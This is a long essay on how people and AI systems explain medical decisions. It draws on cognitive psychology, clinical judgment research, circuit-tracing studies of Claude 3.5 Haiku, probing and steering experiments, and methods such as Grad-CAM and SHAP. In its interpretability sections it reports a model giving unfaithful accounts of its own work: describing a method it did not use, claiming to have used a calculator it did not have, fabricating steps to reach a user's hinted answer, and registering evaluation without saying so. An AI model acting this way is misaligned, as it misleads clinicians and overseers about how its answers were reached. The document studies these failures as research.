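People may prefer simpler explanations partly because they overlook the causes an explanation leaves out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, illustrate this with a clock that has two problems. Fault A would produce both problems, while faults B and C would produce one each. Suppose each fault occurs independently in 80% of clocks. The probability of A without B or C is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2%, and that of B and C without A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The second explanation is four times as likely, but someone who ignores the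 absent faults compares 80% for A with 64% for B and C, and picks A. In three studies with 982 participants in total, people tended to reason this way even when the wording spelled out which causes were absent. They did so less when the absence of a cause was needed to produce the effects.

If readers treat explanations of software similarly, they will give little thought to findings missing from a list, such as the 195 small ones in the 200-finding program. None of these experiments tested that directly, because they asked people to explain symptoms or faults rather than a program's output.

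The preference for simplicity also has limits. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes an experiment with 544 adults and three causal structures. The preference was strong when the causes explained two independent effects and modest when two causes had to combine to produce one effect. In the third structure, people preferred the more complex explanation. In the interviews reported in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), importance scores risked becoming unbelievable to clinicians because they were so simple.

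### Feeling that one understands

A satisfied reader may also overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil (2002) demonstrated this with everyday devices. Participants first rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

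*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone, not hear about radio waves. A clinician who uses a risk score daily could make the same mistake, especially if each score comes with three familiar findings as reasons. Rozenblit and Keil's method suggests checking this by asking the clinician to predict what the software will output if one of those findings changes, before showing the result.

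Easy access to answers may make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that people can mistake what a search engine or an AI system would tell them for their own knowledge, and a shallow explanation for a deep one. Fluency probably contributes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes laypeople who gained unearned confidence from an AI tool's polished explanations. The effect was much weaker in people with clinical training.

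### Reasons people give for their own choices

People can also be wrong about why they themselves did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a classic paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which they asked 52 passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they gave reasons based on the stockings themselves, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

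Nisbett and Wilson also described an experiment in which students judged a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each one changed the judgments. The students then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Their estimates bore little relation to the measured effects, except for judgments of her intelligence. The estimates closely matched the guesses of people who had not read the file and were asked how such details would affect someone's opinion.

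Unlike the stockings experiment, this second result suggests where the reasons came from. The students seem to have relied on common beliefs about what influences people, which outsiders share. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such reports are often right, but they thought this was because the common belief happened to be correct, not because people had observed their own thinking.

Critics soon questioned that conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that the researchers had an unfair advantage, because they found each influence by comparing groups who saw different versions, while each participant saw only one version and could not make the comparison. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to fairly accurately, but are less reliable when asked later why they did what they did.

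In a 2014 critical review, Ben Newell and David Shanks also reinterpreted the stocking study. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right and switches to the next unless it seems worse will end up with the last one. Position would then affect the result without being one of the shopper's reasons, so shoppers who denied that it influenced them would be partly right. This casts doubt on the claim that people have no access to their own reasoning, but the studies still support the narrower claim that people can sincerely give a plausible reason that did not determine their choice.

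### What doctors say and what their judgments show

Researchers can make a similar comparison for doctors, using a method called policy capturing or clinical judgment analysis. A doctor judges a long series of cases in which the findings (called cues in this field) vary. The researcher then fits an equation that predicts the judgments:

judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b_k x_k

Each x is a cue and each b is the weight that best fits the doctor's answers. The researcher also asks the doctor how important each cue is, and compares these stated weights with the fitted ones.

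John Kirwan and colleagues reported the result of one such comparison in the title of a 1986 paper, *Inability of Rheumatologists to Describe Their True Policies for Assessing Rheumatoid Arthritis*. In a 1971 review of judgment research in several fields, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people often overestimate the importance they give to minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. A doctor may list ten considerations when three of them would predict the decision almost as well. The 200-finding program had roughly the opposite problem, since its five-item list was too short.

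Doctors may also combine diagnostic signs more simply than they think. Paul Hoffman, Slovic and Leonard Rorer (1968) asked six radiologists and three trainees to judge from seven signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant. Adding up the signs separately predicted most of their judgments. The largest interaction for any of the nine, in which the meaning of one sign changes with the others, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in that person's judgments, even though this kind of diagnosis supposedly depends on such patterns.

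These equations have the same limitation as importance scores. Hoffman had warned in 1960 that a formula can reproduce a clinician's judgments without describing the mental process behind them, just as the counting network and the pair network give identical outputs. If two cues usually occur together, the fitted weights may also divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily. Ratings of importance may be a poor measure of what people know about themselves, too. Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many students who could not state their weights accurately could still pick out their own set from among other people's, so the rheumatologists may have known more than they could express in numbers.

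Experts sometimes make judgments too quickly to have worked through a list of reasons. In 1975, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists a series of chest films for a fifth of a second each, too briefly for their eyes to search the image. The radiologists identified 70% of the abnormal films, and 97% with unlimited time. In a 2016 study by Karla Evans and colleagues, radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could tell women with breast cancer from healthy women better than chance, even when the image showed only the other breast and so contained no tumour they could cite as a reason.

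Radiologists normally follow a first impression with a careful search. The signs they find may not have caused the impression, but they can confirm or overturn it, and another doctor can look at them. The reason a doctor gives can therefore be useful evidence about the patient even if it doesn't accurately describe how the doctor reached the impression.

### Does a network need reasons if people make theirs up?

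In a 2018 *Wired* interview, *Google's AI Guru Wants Computers to Think More Like Brains*, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the idea of distributed representations, said it would be a "complete disaster" for regulators to insist that AI systems be explainable. He argued that people can't explain most of what they do either. Employers rely partly on gut feeling when they decide whom to hire, and demanding an explanation is "forcing them to make up a story". He also said that a neural network stores what it has learned in perhaps a billion numbers, and that programmers would have solved pedestrian recognition long ago if simple rules were enough. He proposed that regulators judge such systems by how well they perform.

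The evidence supports part of this argument. Nisbett and Wilson showed that people asked for reasons can make up a story, and the studies of doctors show that medical training doesn't prevent this. But people don't usually accept a colleague's reasons just because the colleague offers them. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater accepts that people constantly invent plausible reasons after the fact. He argues that human explanation works anyway because listeners challenge the reasons, ask what would change the answer and notice contradictions over time. He suggests that users should question AI systems in the same way.

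Chater also acknowledges limits to the parallel. People share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body, so they have some basis for inferring how another person reached a conclusion. A language model's justification may have no reliable connection to the computation that produced its answer. A system might also pass every round of questioning and still be unreliable or even deceptive.

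Shared biology is a weaker safeguard against false explanations than it seems. In the study of the job applicant, the outsiders made the same mistakes as the students, so they would have found the students' reasons convincing. Two cardiologists with the same training might also share a false belief about how cardiologists decide. Shared training is more useful for judging whether a colleague's reasons are medically sound and for anticipating the colleague's mistakes.

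Accountability is a stronger point in favour of human explanations. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, argue that medical explanations also distribute responsibility and help sustain trust between doctor and patient. If a surgeon justifies an operation by citing a scan, colleagues, the patient or a court can hold that claim against her, so she has a reason to check the scan, whatever first made her think of operating. A program cannot lose a licence, so only its developer and the clinicians who use it can be held accountable.

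A doctor who reconsiders a case with one symptom removed remembers her first answer and may try to be consistent with it. A researcher can run a network on both versions of the case without the first answer affecting the second, and can repeat the test thousands of times. Researchers can therefore make the comparison that Smith and Miller complained participants never saw, the one that would have revealed the influence. But they have to change the input and run the model again. If they instead ask a language model in conversation what it would have answered without the symptom, its reply may also be wrong.

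Hinton's argument therefore gives good reason to distrust an explanation given with an answer, but much less reason to stop investigating what determined the answer, because researchers can run experiments on a network that would be impossible on a doctor.

### What physicians and patients prefer

Surveys consistently find that clinicians want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They preferred a box around the suspicious area together with a written report, rating this combination above the other methods for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. A physician could rate it highly on all four without knowing whether the report accurately described what the network computed.

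*Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026) tested explanations of a model that predicts health risks in pregnancy. Fourteen clinicians each considered three cases, and in 30 of the 42 responses they preferred a combination of readable rules and SHAP scores. Support was lowest, at 57%, for the complex high-risk case. All the clinicians had less than five years' experience, so more experienced specialists might answer differently.

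Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians want explanations for. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to emphasise technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were more interested in how to act on an output within their existing work.

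Clinicians may also judge an explanation by whether it agrees with them. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one of the methods because "it fits with my ground truth". Other participants valued plausible explanations that could challenge their view as well as reinforce it. One senior doctor said they would rethink a decision if given a plausible explanation.

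A clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, would open an explanation if the software rated a patient as high-risk and the clinician's own estimate was lower, but probably not if the two matched. This fits Miller's account well, with the clinician's judgment as the foil. It also means that some faults could go unnoticed. For example, a program that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them will often reach the same diagnosis as the radiologist, who then has no reason to open the heat map that would expose the shortcut.

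Patients' interests differ somewhat from physicians'. Ploug and Holm expect patients to ask whether all the evidence points to the diagnosis, which alternatives the doctor considered and why the doctor followed the software's advice. Importance scores answer few of these questions. Mattioli and Pelillo similarly say that physicians need enough causal detail to justify a treatment, while patients need an explanation in everyday language that connects their symptoms with causes they can understand.

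A clinical-scenario study from November 2026 compared physicians with people standing in for patients. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), both groups valued explanations that described causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. In an example from *Imaginative Thought*, a bank customer learns that asking for $2,000 less would have secured the loan.

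Developers can check a counterfactual explanation by rerunning the model, but they still need to word it carefully. A patient told "With a lower blood pressure reading, the software would have rated your risk as low" could easily take this to mean that lowering their blood pressure would make them safe. The sentence describes only the software's output, and the medical claim would need separate evidence.

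Faithful explanations in terms of mechanisms are harder to give, because a model that has learned associations from past records may contain nothing that corresponds to the course of a disease. A developer who wants to satisfy both groups could add the mechanism from a textbook or have a language model write it, but neither would show why the diagnostic model chose that diagnosis.

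## What researchers see when they trace the computation inside a model

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the steps between the input and the answer, change one, and see whether the answer changes, so they don't have to rely on the model's own explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. Most of its examples are everyday tasks such as rhyming and adding, but four are short medical cases.

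### How circuit tracing works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which consist of units like those described earlier, process the information at each token.

Most MLP units respond to several unrelated concepts, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, called the replacement model, to reproduce those units' outputs using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time. To label a feature, the researchers looked at passages of text that activate it. If the passages were all about Texas, they labeled it "Texas".

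The replacement model only approximates the original. For each prompt, the researchers measure the gap between the two and add it back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They leave the attention layers in place, copy the attention pattern from the original model and hold it fixed.

Researchers then draw an attribution graph for one token of the answer. The nodes are mostly active features, and each arrow represents the effect of one node on another. A full graph is too large to read, so they prune the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output. Finally, they manually group features with related meanings.

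The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Claude itself and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They choose the labels and groups before they measure the results.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently used the state as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

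Interventions like this could also tell the counting network from the pair network.

### A diagnosis the model had not yet written

In the main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked Haiku which one other symptom to ask about.

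Haiku's answer was "visual disturbances". Its other likely answer was proteinuria, or protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Haiku then wrote in its rationale that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, and that visual disturbances could mean it was progressing to a severe form or to HELLP syndrome, a related condition that damages the liver and blood cells.

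Several features for preeclampsia were active when the model chose its answer, including some that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" itself, although the word does not appear in the prompt and the model had not yet written it. In the graph, features for the patient's pregnancy, symptoms and test results activated the preeclampsia features, which then activated features for other signs of the disease, including the two likely answers.

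Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. The pain, headache and liver results contributed less. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active. These disorders are a sensible alternative diagnosis because they often cause pain in the upper right abdomen.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. The features for associated symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Removing words from the prompt could not have produced this result as directly, because the prompt did not name a diagnosis.

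The experiment is much better evidence for the model's written rationale than the rationale's plausibility is. The model wrote that it was asking about visual disturbances because of preeclampsia, and the experiment shows that the answer did depend on the model's internal features for preeclampsia.

But the rationale is incomplete. It attributes the diagnosis to the presentation as a whole and omits that pregnancy counted most and that a gallbladder problem was the main alternative. It also gives a second reason for asking about the symptoms, the risk of severe disease, which the experiment did not test. Lindsey and colleagues describe the symptoms in the graph as evidence that would confirm preeclampsia, which is a different reason.

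The experiment directly tested the role of the preeclampsia features, but the ranking of the findings comes from the graph alone and so has weaker support. Rerunning the case without the pregnancy could partly check that ranking, although it would also change which diagnoses are medically reasonable.

Even the graph leaves out much of the model's computation. Many other features for medical concepts were active, including some less obviously relevant to the diagnosis. Across their medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, and that some looked more clinically sound than others. A clinician who read only the rationale would learn the main step correctly but could not know about the rest.

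### A sensible question with unclear reasons

In another case, the model's rationale was medically sound, but researchers could not tell whether it was the model's reason. The patient was a 45-year-old man with a month of fatigue and mild shortness of breath, whose ankles swelled by the end of the day. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. It wrote that the symptoms suggested heart failure or another heart problem, and that chest pain would raise suspicion of something more acute and possibly life-threatening.

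The graph explains the heart failure part fairly well. Features for swollen ankles and shortness of breath activated features for heart failure, which contributed to the answer. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, also contributed, but the listed symptoms activated them only weakly. Lindsey and colleagues could not identify a clear source for the rest of these features' activity.

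A cardiologist could defend asking about chest pain, because it helps distinguish acute coronary syndrome from heart failure. But Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under the two diagnoses, or whether the danger of acute coronary syndrome had influenced the answer. The model may simply have linked a heart case to the best-known heart symptom.

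In a third case, a woman develops an unusually severe headache at the gym, and the model suggests asking about neck stiffness. It explains that a stiff neck could indicate a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and the graph contains features for this diagnosis that favour the answer. But features for symptoms of meningitis are also active, although meningitis is not especially likely. Neck stiffness is a classic sign of both conditions. A clinician would have no reason to question the answer or the explanation, so they would never learn that the meningitis features were active.

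### How the model adds and how it describes adding

A medical rationale is hard to compare with the computation behind it because several lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Arithmetic is easier because the computation can be compared with well-known methods.

Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

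When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described a correct method that it had not used.

Researchers suggest that the model's explanation of addition differs from how it adds because it learned the two separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. A model could likewise learn to explain medical conclusions by imitating textbooks and published case discussions, even if it reaches those conclusions another way, although an example from arithmetic can't show how often that happens.

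### Working backwards from a hint

In the addition example, the model gave its explanation after the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a case where a model wrote out its steps first, but the answer influenced the steps. Writing the steps first might make them more likely to describe the model's real reasoning, since they can affect what it writes next, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

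The problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot calculate directly. In one version, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph, though their method could have missed one.

In another version, the user said that they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so 4 could be right only if the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, the model divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote the result as if it were the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

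The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer, and each time the model wrote steps that ended in the suggested number. They repeated the test with a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. The model found the square root of 64 and, despite some second-guessing, reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

Doctors often mention the diagnosis they suspect when they ask for advice. A model could work backwards from that suggestion in the same way, and its reasons would then look like independent confirmation of the doctor's view. Researchers would need to test models on clinical questions to learn whether this happens often.

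### What an attribution graph leaves out

The published diagrams are easy to follow partly because the researchers removed much of the detail. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The replacement model already differs from Claude, pruning removes many of the remaining connections, and grouping merges features that may not do exactly the same thing. The study's most consistent finding was that the computation was complex even for simple prompts. A faithful description would apparently need an overwhelmingly large graph.

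A grouped graph therefore has some of the same problems as a short list of symptoms. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and a clinician may find the result convincing because it resembles the way doctors reason.

Researchers also have to use judgment when they label a feature. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The label "adds 6 and 9" fits both arithmetic problems and citations, but someone who had seen only citations might have chosen a very different label.

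The method also misses some causes. It can show what information the attention layers moved, but not why they moved it. In the cosine example, it could not explain why the model attended to the user's hint. It also has trouble explaining why something did not happen, because the graph shows the features that were active. This gap matters in medicine, where an investigator may want to know why a model failed to consider a diagnosis.

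Testing the graph on the original model helps, but some successful tests are uninformative. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activity in some layers at fixed values during an intervention, which guarantees that certain effects will match the graph. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, which is why the switch from visual disturbances to decreased appetite is persuasive.

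These cases may not be typical. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. The four medical cases were also simple, with textbook symptoms. They show that a model can use an unspoken diagnosis as an intermediate step, but they provide no basis for estimating how often the model's written reasons match its computation.

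Tracing is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, estimates that each circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts with only tens of words. A patient's notes can run to thousands of words.

More generally, methods for looking inside networks can find convincing patterns where none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Several methods for interpreting AI, including some that test cause and effect, have similarly produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights,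 which have learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. The preeclampsia case meets this standard reasonably well, since suppressing a random pattern would be unlikely to switch the model's answer to a symptom of the other main diagnosis. But it is only one case. A stronger test would suppress many diagnoses and compare the effects with those of equally strong interventions on unrelated features.

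### Several routes to one diagnosis

Tan, Xue and colleagues have since drawn attribution graphs for medical questions in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, using Gemma2-2b, a much smaller language model that anyone can download. They found that some routes from symptoms to diagnosis were direct, which they call pattern matching, while others passed through intermediate medical concepts.

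The indirect route was sometimes worse. In one case, a direct route led from fever, weight loss and thrush (a fungal infection) to HIV, the correct diagnosis. A longer route led from fever to flu, then to pneumococcal infection and finally to tuberculosis. Pneumococcus does not cause tuberculosis, but the model gave this route more weight and got the diagnosis wrong. A reader who saw only the longer route might have taken it for careful reasoning.

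Tan and colleagues then trained the model further on medical questions. The model now gave the correct diagnosis, and its new graph looked more like medical reasoning, with features for viruses and other pathogens leading to opportunistic infections, immune deficiency and HIV. The researchers describe this as a move towards "genuine causal understanding". That seems premature, because accuracy on their wider medical test rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%, and they identified correct and incorrect reasoning by hand in just ten examples.

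*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that such mixtures are normal in language models. It compares a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. Some jurors have relevant expertise and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury must deliver a single verdict.

The comparison helps explain why a good explanation is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person. If a doctor can explain a disease well, a colleague can reasonably expect her to diagnose it well too. In a language model, different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the diagnosis, as they did for the two accounts of addition.

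Queloz and Beckmann also point out that several combinations of mechanisms may each be enough for a task, so that none is necessary. Suppressing one mechanism may then change nothing because another takes over. This is the same problem as with overdetermined answers, but inside the model.

Some researchers propose that trust in a model should depend on whether sound mechanisms are reliably active and control its output. That is a sensible aim, but a doctor cannot check those mechanisms during a consultation.

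### Finding medical concepts in a model

Tracing a single answer takes so much work that many researchers ask the simpler question of where a model represents medical concepts. In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) used four techniques, including removing layers, to roughly map where five models represent ages, symptoms, diseases and drugs. In Llama3.3-70B, the largest Llama model they examined, they found that most processing of medical knowledge took place in the first half of the layers. Maps like these could help researchers decide where to look, but they are too coarse to explain an individual diagnosis.

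Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for more specific concepts. They took 8,617 hospital discharge summaries, each with a main diagnosis recorded by a professional coder, and sorted them into 17 broad groups, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They then searched eleven open models for internal features that could distinguish one group from the others.

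They measured success with the AUC, which here is the probability that a feature is more active for a randomly chosen summary from the group than for one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best single features scored between 0.80 and 0.92 in Qwen models and between 0.70 and 0.90 in Gemma models.

The features responded to more than disease names. In the Qwen models, a diagnosis entered on its own activated only two or three of the ten best features for its group. Fewer than one in ten responded to summaries from a neighbouring group, and almost none responded to sentences about geography, sport or food.

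However, a concept that researchers can find inside a model may have no effect on its answers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore increased the activity associated with each group to see whether the models' behavior changed. In a simulation of realistic use, the Qwen models then made between 1.1 and 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the models can use these representations.

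Circulatory disease is a very broad category. Evidence that a model has features for it does not show why the model diagnosed a particular patient with a blood clot in the lung rather than a heart attack. Answering that question would require tracing the model's computation for that patient.

### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

Reading information inside a model would be more useful if it also helped people correct the model's mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using 400 short cases. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

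A general-purpose model, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, and it separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. The model therefore seemed to contain the information needed to recognise most hazards, even when its written answer missed them.

Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the information the model encodes and its output. That figure is misleading because it is an AUC minus a detection rate, and the two measure different things. The researchers also trained the probe on the physicians' judgments, which gave it an advantage over the model.

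The mix of cases may also have made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of these contained hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 of them contained hazards. A classifier that only identified which set a case came from would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better, but part of its success could come from differences in writing style between the two sets.

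The researchers next tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the models' internal activity. They tested three methods on Qwen and a fourth on Steerling-8B, a model with built-in labels for medical concepts.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labelled medical concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard-related internal features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
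| Shifting Qwen's activity towards that seen in detected hazards | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| A similar shift at one layer later and ten times the strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method did more harm than good. Oddly, its best result came from suppressing the concepts linked to hazards, and suppressing random concepts had a similar effect. Only the last method clearly helped, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

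The second method's complete failure may be due more to the tool than to the model, and a better set of features might produce a different result. Basu and colleagues trained their own set of 16,384 features on just these 400 cases, and about 1,455 were active for each token. Lindsey and colleagues had 30 million features, which were active much more selectively.

Still, the study shows why finding a concept inside a model is not enough to explain its answer. Suppose a probe reported that the model represented a hazard, but the model answered that the patient could wait. Both the report and the answer could be accurate. A hospital might reasonably use the probe as a separate alarm, but it would be wrong to present the probe's result as the reason for the model's answer.

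### Changes in what researchers are trying to do

Some researchers think networks' internal workings will prove easier to read than these studies suggest. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units through superposition. He argues that the best-known evidence came from flaws in an early image network and from weak tools. He reports that in similar networks with an improved design, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret.

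Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own units instead of a replacement model with error nodes, which would remove one source of distortion. The computation would still not be short, because thousands of readable units can interact in ways nobody can summarise in three symptoms.

Two leading research teams have turned away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now concentrates more on safety work that could be useful within about 18 months.

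One of Lindsey's reasons is that as models improve, more of their computation can take place without appearing in their written reasoning. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anyone who relies on such a model's written steps may therefore see less of how it reached an answer, even if every step is accurate.

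Newer tools try to make a model's internal activity readable without a full graph. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers, where one might look for an unspoken diagnosis. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates internal activity into ordinary prose. One language model writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

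This check is useful because a description that left out most of the information would make reconstruction difficult. But the training does not directly reward faithfulness, so a fluent description could still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main examples with other methods. Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions suggested that the model had sometimes registered that it was being tested without stating this in its output.

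## Tests of heat maps and importance scores on medical models

Tracing one answer through a language model can take an expert hours. Heat maps and importance scores are much faster to produce. In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, da Silva (2026) timed Grad-CAM at 0.04 seconds for a small tissue image. These methods are fast because they use approximations, which differ from method to method.

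### Where the approximations enter

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Each layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps, that record where its filters responded. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a single layer, usually the last. For each one, it measures how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the activity rose slightly, and averages this over the whole grid to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps:

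heat map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α_K A_K)

Here A_k is a feature map and α_k its weight. The ReLU removes net evidence against the diagnosis from the map. The software then stretches the small grid over the full image. In the chest X-ray networks studied in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the grid was 14 cells on each side and the image was usually about 2,000 pixels on each side, so each cell covered roughly 143 by 143 pixels. A grid that coarse cannot outline a thin tube, even if the network detected it well.

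Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline to the input, gives each pixel this score:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the line)

where xᵢ is the pixel's brightness in the scan and bᵢ its brightness in the baseline. Software estimates the average from a limited number of steps, but the choice of baseline usually matters more. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever its role, because xᵢ − bᵢ is zero. On a chest X-ray, the air around a collapsed lung is dark, so this baseline gives little credit to one of the main signs of the condition. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, advises developers to report the baseline and the number of steps, and for Grad-CAM the layer.

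LIME divides the image into patches, blacks out random combinations of them and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model that gives each patch a weight. Da Silva used 10,000 masked copies of each image. The result depends on how the software divides the image, and the network may react oddly to black patches if its training images had none. A linear model also cannot represent a unit that activates only when fever and neck stiffness are both present. When tumour filled the entire image, LIME gave every patch a low weight, because masking any one patch left enough tumour for the network to give the same answer.

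SHAP estimates Shapley values, which require the network's output for a patient with some findings missing. A network usually can't run with missing inputs, so the software replaces them with values from a reference group. For images, da Silva used 200 tumour-free samples as the reference group and a version of SHAP that passes credit back through the layers instead of testing every combination of inputs.

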